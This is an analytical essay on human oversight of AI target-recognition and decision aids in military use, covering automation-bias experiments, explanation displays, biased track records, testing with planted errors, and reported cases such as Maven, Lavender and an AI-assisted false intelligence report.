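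When operators have only seconds to act, an extra step can defeat the purpose of the system. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that Navy F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Human input, then, isn't always safer. But the jet's computer is carrying out a launch that people have already ordered, while a targeting aid helps to decide what to attack. The example is therefore more relevant to guiding an interceptor in its final phase than to deciding that a track is hostile.

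In 2026, ARI, a US policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven.

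These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them. Recognizing a car in the next lane is much easier than deciding whether a distant truck belongs to an army, so five seconds may be enough to notice that something is wrong but not to find out what. ARI accepts that time alone doesn't guarantee oversight.

The exemption is a larger problem, because ARI's main historical example is Patriot, the kind of defensive system that the rule would probably exempt. ARI also says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that it had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing, because the crew had far longer and still approved the shot.

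For missile defense, useful friction probably has to come before the attack, when people choose the operating mode, set the criteria for a threat and mark the routes of friendly aircraft. A crew can spend an hour on those choices and still respond within seconds when an attack comes.

### Friction only where it seems necessary

Applying the same friction to every case uses up the operator's patience on easy ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing functions for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, considering the AI's uncertainty and how much the person likes mental effort. Fogliato and colleagues similarly suggest varying the procedure with the AI's confidence, but neither paper tests the idea.

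An invented example shows the attraction and the danger of requiring an extra check only for low-scoring labels. An aid produces 1,000 labels. Of the 700 that score at least 0.9, 35 are wrong, as are 90 of the other 300. Operators catch 20% of wrong labels without an extra check and 40% with one. If only labels below 0.9 trigger the check, operators come to treat the rest as safe and catch 5% of the errors among them.

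| Extra check applied to | Number of extra checks | Wrong labels caught, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 25 |
| All labels | 1,000 | 50 |
| Labels scoring below 0.9 | 300 | 38 |

Checking only the 300 labels that trigger a check achieves three quarters of the result of checking all thousand, with less than a third of the work. If checking all thousand made operators so careless that they caught only 30% of the wrong labels, it would do no better than checking the 300.

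Now suppose that the enemy deploys decoys and the aid gives high confidence scores to wrong labels. There are still 125 wrong labels, but 80 of them score at least 0.9. With the triggered check, operators catch about 22 wrong labels, fewer than the 25 they would have caught with no extra checks. They take the lack of a prompt as a kind of endorsement, so they are less likely to question the high-scoring labels, which now most need a second look.

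Other triggers miss different errors. A check prompted by disagreement between sensors can expose a decoy that fools a camera but not a radar. It fails if the decoy fools both or if only one sensor covers the target. A check for unusual classes would make an analyst look again at a crane labeled "launcher", since launchers are rare, but not at an ambulance labeled "truck".

Nearby civilians are a better trigger in one respect, because their presence makes a mistake more serious whatever the model's confidence. But the software can miss them. A detector without a class for pedestrians won't report any, and cameras don't show people inside buildings. The check should therefore also use maps of homes, schools and hospitals, and it shouldn't treat an image with no detected people as evidence that nobody is nearby.

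Designers could combine these triggers and add a random sample of confident, apparently ordinary labels. Checking 5% of the 700 high-scoring labels would add only 35 checks. These checks would catch few errors directly, but operators could no longer assume that an object without a prompt was safe, and a run of mistakes in the sample would indicate that the scores were no longer reliable. Designers could also require the full check for every target nomination, since nominations should be far fewer than boxes.

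The choice that triggers the extra work also matters. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists might have to write down their reasons, or get a second opinion, when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This may suit a hospital that worries about missed disease. In a targeting system, the same rule would let an analyst confirm "launcher" with one click but require written reasons or a second opinion to call the object a bus, which would again make acceptance the default. To discourage mistaken attacks, the extra step should apply to confirming the launcher.

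### The argument over speed and review

The military case for speed is that a force gains an advantage by observing, deciding and acting before its enemy. A launcher found at noon may be gone by one o'clock, or it may fire first and kill people on one's own side. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) add the organizational argument that the common demand for "meaningful human control" assumes people will micromanage machines with little autonomy. They would rather have commanders set the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, then let people and machines carry out the task within those bounds, as many Western armies already claim to do with subordinates.

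Critics reply that speed leaves the operator with no real role. Dickerson calls it a design failure to give a person no job except approving a machine's actions. Nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and the skills needed to spot an error fade without use. ARI likewise argues that under time pressure operators approve the machine's choices instead of making their own.

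Kahn agrees with the critics that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. But she thinks armed forces can manage the risk through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, because they have unusual control over who uses their systems and how. The cadets' results are compatible with this, although they don't show that training was the cause.

Dickerson goes further, writing that an illusion of oversight is worse than none. The heart-sound experiment offers some evidence against that. Participants followed far too much bad advice, but they still got 58% of the recordings right when the AI was wrong every time, so they were a poor safeguard but much better than none. Dickerson's claim would hold if having a reviewer led developers to release a worse system or commanders to attack more freely, which a laboratory experiment can't measure.

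Review conflicts less with speed when the time savings come from gathering information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that MSS reportedly gave senior commanders in the Iran war information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An added minute of review would leave most of that gain intact. At that campaign's rate of roughly 340 targets a day, a minute per target would take one person less than six hours a day. At the Army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour, it would require about 17 more people, nearly doubling the 20-person cell meant to make those decisions. The objection to review is therefore much stronger at the rate the Army wants than at the rate it has actually struck targets.

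Setting limits in advance, as Hepworth and colleagues prefer, would reduce the number of separate approvals, but everyone involved would have to remember which limits were in force. A failure to do so led to the Patriot firing on the F-18.

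## Explanations, stated track records and feedback

A forcing function makes an operator think about a label, but this is more useful if the operator knows when the aid tends to be wrong. Operators might learn this by watching the aid make mistakes, by reading an explanation beside each label, or by seeing its past accuracy. Experiments have tested all three methods, which often changed how much people trusted the aid without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

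### The camouflaged soldier

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an imperfect automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

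Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can lead analysts to excuse them. An analyst who has been told that the aid confuses crane booms with missile tubes may dismiss a wrong "launcher" label as that known error and keep trusting the label when no crane is involved. The explanation would improve the analyst's reliance on the aid only if it led the analyst to look more closely at anything with a boom.

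A good reputation can have a similar effect. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) reports that when an aid was described as "expert", people were likely to confirm targets it had falsely identified.

### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later did. Participants first practiced on five aircraft with immediate feedback, then judged ten partly hidden ones. In most rounds they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

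Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to overestimate it, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. The results roughly followed that pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

Those rates alone don't show that the most knowledgeable people relied on the AI appropriately, since someone who ignores good advice also switches less. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. When they switched between a right and a wrong answer on an AI's advice, about half of the least knowledgeable ended up with the right one, compared with nearly 70% of the most knowledgeable. But very few participants were experts. Only 25 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

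People were also more likely to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The researchers randomized this description separately from whether the advice was right, so one did not indicate the other. Participants with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while those with low scores switched at nearly the same rate for both. People may need some skill before a statement about testing affects how they use the advice.

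The main limit is that the respondents were members of the public, not operators. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but the later experiment with West Point cadets suggests otherwise. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the civilians in the comparison group.

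The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. This could mean that training reduces over-reliance but not under-reliance. However, these percentages are based on about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with any AI advice, so they may include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

### How heat maps and example displays work

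The cadets received a recommendation with no explanation. Software can also try to show what a label is based on, most often with a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier.

A method called LIME makes a heat map by covering parts of the image. It hides many combinations of patches, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a simple formula that gives every patch a weight. If "launcher" scores 0.90 on the full image, 0.30 with the boom hidden and 0.85 with the wheels hidden, the boom gets the hottest color.

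Another method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal calculations. Near its output, an image classifier typically holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one visual feature appears at each place. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much it raises the score for the chosen class, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the image. In a common design, the network averages each grid before scoring the class, so that

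class score = average over all positions of (weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …) + a constant

The sum in brackets is the heat map. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map only rearranges the class score, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision. If the classifier mistakes a crane for a launcher because of its boom, the map will highlight the boom, which is also what an operator would expect it to highlight on a real launcher.

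An example-based explanation instead shows the training images most similar to the new one, with their labels. The software finds them by comparing the features the network computes for each image. An operator who sees the crane displayed beside four launchers might notice the hook and the missing missile tube, which a heat map wouldn't show as differences. But the software can always find a closest match, even when nothing in the training data is similar, so the display should also show how close the match is.

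### Do explanations expose mistakes?

Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers at one hospital, then tested heat maps on chest X-rays from that hospital and from others elsewhere in the US and in Vietnam. On one set of X-rays, the hottest point of the better classifier's Grad-CAM maps was inside the area outlined by radiologists in 58% of cases. When other radiologists were asked to mark the finding, their marks were inside that area in 89% of cases.

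They then tested whether the classifier was more likely to be right when its heat map was concentrated on the chest. At the Vietnamese hospitals, 57% of the classifier's findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting findings by map concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all. A rule for reading heat maps that developers learn in one theater might therefore fail in another.

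No radiologist looked at the maps in this test, and a person might notice something that a measure of concentration does not capture. However, Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which clinicians saw explanations from a systematically biased model, and the explanations did not offset the harm the model caused.

Many other studies of heat maps measure whether people like them. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants chose which map gave the clearest and most accurate explanation after seeing the correct label, which an operator wouldn't have. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. A map that made people trust wrong classifications would get a high trust rating, even though it would serve operators badly in a targeting cell.

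*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a more demanding test, in which people studied a classifier's decisions with explanations and then predicted its output on new images. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse than no explanations did. Predicting a classifier's output is different from catching its mistakes, since an operator who mistakes a crane for a launcher could correctly predict that the classifier will label it a launcher and still miss the error.

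The largest of these experiments on people's final decisions used text instead of images. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave 1,626 people beer reviews, book reviews or law-school admission questions. In earlier studies that reported a benefit from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together, so anything that made people agree with the AI would have looked helpful. This experiment therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants.

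People working with the AI did better on every task than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant gain over showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced this effect, presumably because it made people consider the alternative. In our crane example, the software would have to show the evidence for "crane" as well as "launcher", which it can't do if "crane" isn't on its list.

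Heat maps are easier to justify as a tool for developers. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) note that nobody can review enough individual maps to find recurring patterns, and they propose adding up the influence of named parts across many images. A table of these totals could show that an aid recognizes launchers largely by the concrete pads under them. The developers could retrain the aid, or at least warn operators that it may miss launchers parked on grass.

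### One accuracy figure or several

A warning about launchers on grass is more useful if it includes a number. Unlike a confidence score, which describes one detection, a track record describes how the aid has done on many similar ones. The invented record below shows why a single overall figure can mislead.

| Conditions | Detections checked | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 760 | 95% |
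| Snow | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90% figure is the aid's accuracy across this mix of weather, not in either kind alone. In a winter campaign where four in five detections come from snowy scenes, the same aid would be right 75% of the time. Its accuracy might also vary with the sensor, terrain and type of vehicle.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people benefit from separate figures. They recruited 225 online workers to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, or to name the subjects of satellite images or bird photographs. Some worked without AI, some had a simulated AI described as 90% accurate, and some had the same AI plus a warning on images or reviews of a kind it usually got wrong. For example, workers might be told that the AI confused two woodpecker species 80% of the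 time.

The warnings helped most with birds. On the woodpeckers, people who had the AI without warnings did worse than people with no AI, and the warnings removed that harm. Across all the bird photographs, people with warnings were more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone.

On the satellite images, neither version of the AI made a significant difference overall. Unaided people were already right about 90% of the time, while the AI was right on only 73% of the images it was given, despite its stated accuracy of 90%. On the hotel reviews, people with warnings did better than people with no AI, but mainly because they relied more on the AI where there was no warning. The warning made no significant difference on one kind of review, where the AI was right only 20% of the time. As in the heart-sound experiment, people did not take advantage of a usually wrong AI by reversing its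 answers.

The gains are tentative because each condition had about 25 people, and overall accuracy with the warnings was significantly higher than with no AI but not significantly higher than with the same AI without warnings. The warnings did not change people's stated trust in the AI. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, where information about a system made people's confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

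Separate accuracy figures for each condition are reliable only if each is based on enough cases. If the aid was right on 14 of 20 detections in snow, its true accuracy there could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If it was right on 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Dividing the record by four kinds of weather, three sensors, five terrains and ten vehicle types creates 600 combinations, so 6,000 checked detections would leave an average of only ten for each.

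The display could show the aid's track record for the narrowest group with at least, say, 100 past cases, along with the count. "Right 140 times out of 200 in snow, all sensors" is less specific than an operator might want, but it is more reliable than "right 3 times out of 4" for launchers seen by one radar in snowy woodland.

Showing operators the conditions may help even without a track record. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, had online participants decide whether to land a probe on Mars. In one version, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition that participants didn't know about. Those who saw information about dust storms, satellite positions and the angle of entry before the AI's advice made better judgments and better recognized where it failed. Part of the benefit may have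 come from knowing more about the landing, which is also a good reason to show an analyst the weather and viewing angle.

### Feedback that arrives late or never

Participants in the aircraft experiment learned immediately whether their practice answers were right. But an analyst who confirms a launcher may not learn whether that was correct for days, or may change shifts before anyone checks. By the time feedback arrives, the analyst may have judged thousands of other images and forgotten what made this one convincing.

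Analysts are less likely to get feedback on detections they reject. A targeting cell has little reason to send a drone back to something an analyst has dismissed as a bus. The target board in Stanley's demonstration had a column for targets awaiting damage assessment, but none for rejected detections. If the bus was really a launcher, the analyst may never find out. Launchers that the aid didn't box may leave no record.

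A track record based only on the labels analysts accepted can overstate an aid's accuracy. For example, an aid might label 1,000 vehicles "launcher" when 700 of them are launchers. Analysts accept 665 of the real launchers and 150 of the 300 mistakes. If investigators later establish what every accepted vehicle was, they will find that 665 of 815, or 82%, were launchers. That is higher than the aid's real accuracy of 70% because the analysts removed half of its mistakes from the sample.

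The figure rises further if the investigators keep the original label for wrecks they can't identify. If they do this for half of the 150 mistakes, the record shows 740 launchers out of 815, or 91%. An operator who reads that number would trust the aid far too much, even though nobody has falsified the record.

Personal experience can also lead operators to trust an aid too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators have few mistakes to learn from when an aid seldom fails, and an aid will seem to fail seldom if nobody investigates its failures.

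Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend training operators on what an AI system can and can't do, with a feedback loop from the operator to the software. They also want armed forces to monitor the performance of both the operators and the software. These proposals are sensible, but a feedback loop can make matters worse if developers treat an analyst's acceptance as proof that a label was right. In the example, they would retrain the aid on 150 false launchers.

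A unit could reduce the bias by investigating a random sample of rejected detections. The analysts in the example rejected 185 vehicles, including 35 launchers, so a sample of 50 would probably include about nine launchers. Checking the sample would take drone time, and some vehicles would have moved before anyone looked. The unit could use less drone time by mixing archived images with known answers into the analyst's queue and revealing each answer immediately. This would give feedback on both acceptances and rejections, though old images may not resemble the current campaign and experienced analysts might learn to spot them.

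### When people with AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI did separately and how well they did together. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results.

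People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does with class labels.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks:

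| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. In a targeting cell, whether the analyst or the aid performs better could depend on the weather. The aid might do better than the analyst on clear days and worse in snow. Recording both their track records separately for each condition would show when the analyst's disagreement deserves more weight.

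Whether an experiment showed people explanations or confidence made no significant difference to how the combination of person and AI performed, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention. This is a reason to doubt that explanations help in general, but results varied greatly between experiments, so a particular display might still help with a particular task. The comparison also covers only measured performance, and an army may have legal or moral reasons to keep a person in the decision even where the aid alone would score higher.

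In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI might do better if each handled only the parts of a task they were better at, but only three of the experiments tried this, and the average gain in those three could have been due to chance.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has since compared the two approaches on 122 questions about which an AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but did not meaningfully improve it on the 76 the AI had got wrong. When people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, their accuracy stayed close to the baseline on both groups.

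## Testing before fielding and the record in war

Most experiments on labels, scores and explanations used volunteers and simple tasks, so an army that wants to know whether its operators catch an aid's mistakes has to test them on its own display. US rules require testing of weapon interfaces, but a targeting system could satisfy them without anyone measuring whether operators catch its mistakes. Wartime use also provides evidence, though much of it comes from anonymous officials and unreleased inquiries.

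### What the rules ask of a display

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main US policy on weapons that automate part of the targeting process. The January 2023 version requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts.

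These requirements fit some of the air-defense failures better than others. Clear feedback on system status might have reminded the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that his batteries were in automatic mode. The *Vincennes*'s altitude readout is a harder case, because any trained operator could understand the number, but the display didn't show whether it was rising or falling. Similarly, an operator can easily understand a plain box labeled "truck" even when the object isn't a truck.

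The directive applies to weapon systems. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that cue potential targets to an operator, who then selects which to engage. A target recognition aid built into an armed drone would fall under it. It is less clear whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System (MSS), which is separate software that serves many units and most of whose users never fire anything. But the more directly MSS passes a target to a weapon, the weaker the case for treating it as only an information system. Probasco lists the directive first among the policies that guide the Pentagon's use of AI, but only in a footnote, and doesn't specify which of the directive's requirements MSS had to meet.

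The military's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, covers equipment of all kinds, so it can apply to decision-support software that doesn't count as a weapon. The 2020 edition, MIL-STD-1472H, sets criteria for features such as legibility, controls and alarms. It generally binds a company only if the Pentagon writes it into the contract. A display could meet the criteria for text size and contrast and still show only one label when the classifier scored two candidates almost equally.

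Standards also need someone to enforce them. *Machine Failing* describes how the Navy replaced the mechanical throttles on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with touch screens. The change conflicted with Pentagon standards and with the principles of the Navy's own human-factors engineers, whom the project hadn't consulted. In 2017 the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

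### Users heard too late

*Machine Failing* traces such accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" model, the buyer fixes the requirements first, and the contractor then designs, writes, tests and delivers the program in that order. Operators mostly comment near the end. If they find the altitude display confusing then, correcting it means reopening the design, which may cost more than anyone will pay.

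Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted an altitude-change indicator, recalls that after RCA sent the Navy a requirements document for Aegis, the Navy came back for only one meeting of a few hours. John Hawley tested an early Patriot interface that was so easy to trigger by accident that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway.

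The tests could also be too easy. Three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown, the General Accounting Office published a report on Aegis testing, based on interviews it had finished months before the accident. Threats in the tests came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left shortly before an attack began. Crews could predict roughly where and when a threat would appear and what kind it would be, and a crew that already knows an attack is coming doesn't have to decide whether an approaching aircraft is an airliner.

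There are two established rival explanations for accidents. The first is that they are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little time to correct a mistake. The second is that they result from inexperienced crews and poor organization. *Machine Failing* argues that late user involvement often underlies both, because it produces systems that are needlessly complicated and hard for crews to manage.

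The argument has a gap, though, because military software typically followed the waterfall model. Most accidents would therefore involve waterfall software whatever their cause, and the article doesn't count the waterfall systems that worked safely. For contrast, it cites flight-planning software from the 2021 Kabul evacuation, whose developers fixed an overload within 12 hours with help from users. But that was a single 17-day operation, and a badly timed flight is a different kind of mistake from a wrongly identified target. The better evidence for the argument is that Jaffe's objection and the Patriot test results came before the accidents.

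### Ninety days at a time

Maven's developers worked differently with the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to coincide with military exercises. Officers set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. In principle, someone with Jaffe's complaint could have asked for a new indicator and tried it about three months later. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside soldiers and marines, taught them the software and noted which features they found useful or frustrating. At one point, two companies were competing on the interface.

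This answers the complaint that the military hears from users too late, but it doesn't show that the cycles tested whether users caught errors. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency. The published results cover speed and staffing, but not how many wrong targets operators rejected.

A team judged on efficiency has a reason to remove any step users find annoying, even one that catches mistakes. User feedback may not reveal the harm, because soldiers can complain about a slow menu but not about a wrong label they never noticed. *Machine Failing* favors faster cycles but warns that the Pentagon often promotes them for efficiency instead of safety.

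The soldiers noticed some errors, including an algorithm that got worse as the weather changed. A contractor, the MORSE Corporation, also tested the system continuously. Probasco studied how the program was organized, not its test results, so the military may have measured how well soldiers caught errors without publishing the figures.

Frequent updates can make an operator's knowledge of the aid's errors out of date. An operator may have learned that the aid confuses cranes with launchers. If the next version handles cranes well but confuses fuel trucks with launchers, the operator may trust the label too much when the aid marks a fuel truck as a launcher. With four releases a year, results from last year's exercise may not apply to the current version.

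### Planting mistakes in an exercise

An exercise could directly measure how well operators catch errors. Testers would take archived video and images in which they know what every object is, then insert wrong detections among the correct ones. Different mistakes would test different parts of the display.

| Planted mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A bus labeled "military truck" | The video itself |
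| A crane labeled "launcher" | A second candidate label, or a closer look |
| A label that moves to another vehicle under a bridge | The track's history |
| One drone report that arrives twice, by different routes | The original source of each report |
| A building that has changed use since the photograph | The date of the image |

The operators would work at their normal pace with their normal software. The planted mistakes would have to be rare, perhaps 2% of detections, because people who find an error every few minutes start looking harder than they would in a real campaign. The mistakes would also have to be unpredictable, unlike the threats in the Aegis tests.

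Testers would count how many planted mistakes the operators stopped and how many correct detections they rejected. Without the second count, a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Suppose operators stop 60% of the mistakes with the ordinary display and 75% with one that shows a label's history. Testers would need about 150 planted mistakes for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Twenty operators with eight mistakes each would provide 160. If 2% of detections were planted mistakes, each operator would review 400 detections, which would take about three hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. A real test would need somewhat more planted mistakes, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, but it would still be a modest addition to an exercise that already involves live fire.

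The test should follow each mistake through the whole chain of approval, because an evaluation that ended with the analysts would miss the effect of what the next officer sees. Suppose the analysts stop 60 of 100 planted mistakes. If the next officer watches the video afresh and stops half of the rest, 20 get through. If that officer sees only a card that reads "launcher" and stops one in ten, 36 get through.

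Even if operators stopped all 50 mistakes in a small test, the true rate of missed mistakes could plausibly be as high as 6%. An exercise also can't reproduce the fear and exhaustion of war, so its results would probably overstate how well operators would do in combat.

Airport screening software routinely uses a version of this method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then telling the screener about the test. Doing the same in a live targeting system would be dangerous, because an analyst who accepted a planted launcher could start a real target nomination. Testers would have to limit the planted mistakes to exercises or block them from moving beyond the analyst's screen.

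### The 2024 accuracy figures

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms. The algorithms' accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

These figures are out of date. Image models have improved a great deal, so the 60% shouldn't be used as an estimate for the aid that US forces used in 2026. The figures also leave out false alarms and don't show how accurate soldiers were when they used Maven.

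The newer figures in news reports mostly count targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that MSS, with Anthropic's Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, and that US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. Neither number measures how many targets the software or its users identified correctly.

### A vehicle in Barisha

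Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, describes an early strike in which a detection seems to have mattered. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, also describes the strike and includes a survivor's account. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

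Helicopters then fired on a vehicle about 300 meters from the raid. The survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The detection was a success by the usual measures of accuracy, because the software found a vehicle that was there. But the detection didn't show whether the people inside were fighters or farm workers. The software brought the vehicle to a commander's attention in the middle of a raid, when any unexpected vehicle could look like a threat.

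The published account doesn't describe the label, the score or the color of any box, or what else the commander knew. So it is evidence that a correct detection can lead to a disputed killing, but not that a better display would have prevented that killing.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. Maven's developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published in The Intercept, reports the same investigation as Shabibi (2026), so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

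A rise in civilian deaths after Maven's arrival doesn't show that Maven caused it. In March 2017, nine months earlier, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the air campaign grew. As an invented example, suppose a force goes from 20 strikes a year to 60 and civilian deaths rise from 10 to 24. Deaths more than double, but deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4. An increase in deaths per strike wouldn't show that Maven was the cause either, since looser rules allow strikes that commanders would previously have considered too risky.

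To separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, an investigator would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that didn't. The number of US strikes that Maven aided is classified.

Shabibi's narrower conclusion is easier to defend. He found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Those claims remain unproved, though his finding doesn't refute them. The military has records that could support them and could release at least a summary.

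### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most detailed public account of hurried review is journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, Israeli software that rates how likely a person in Gaza is to be a militant. Lavender works from data about people, unlike target recognition aids that draw boxes on images, but a person also has to accept or reject its output.

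Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, described a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding the system about 90% accurate. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss almost every wrongly marked man. According to the sources, the errors included police officers, civil defense workers and people who happened to share a militant's name. An exercise with planted mistakes would have exposed this weakness quickly, because operators would have approved nearly all the wrongly marked men.

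The Israeli army denied the account, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since software that cross-references sources can also produce a rating. The dispute over review is more serious. Officers under pressure could have ignored a rule requiring independent examination, but outsiders can't check because neither side has published the screens or the approval logs.

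### A chatbot's finding in an official format

Operators can also be misled about who or what reached a conclusion. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military began planning an operation in response. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes preparations to intercept and board the vessel, based on CNN's four anonymous sources.

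Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, according to a CNN account quoted in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026). They found that an analyst at a special operations command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had wrongly identified the ship's cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was.

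*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the CNN article, adds that the chatbot had combined public shipping data with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, a form that officers learn to treat as vetted. If this is right, readers had reason to trust the report and no sign that its central claim came from a chatbot.

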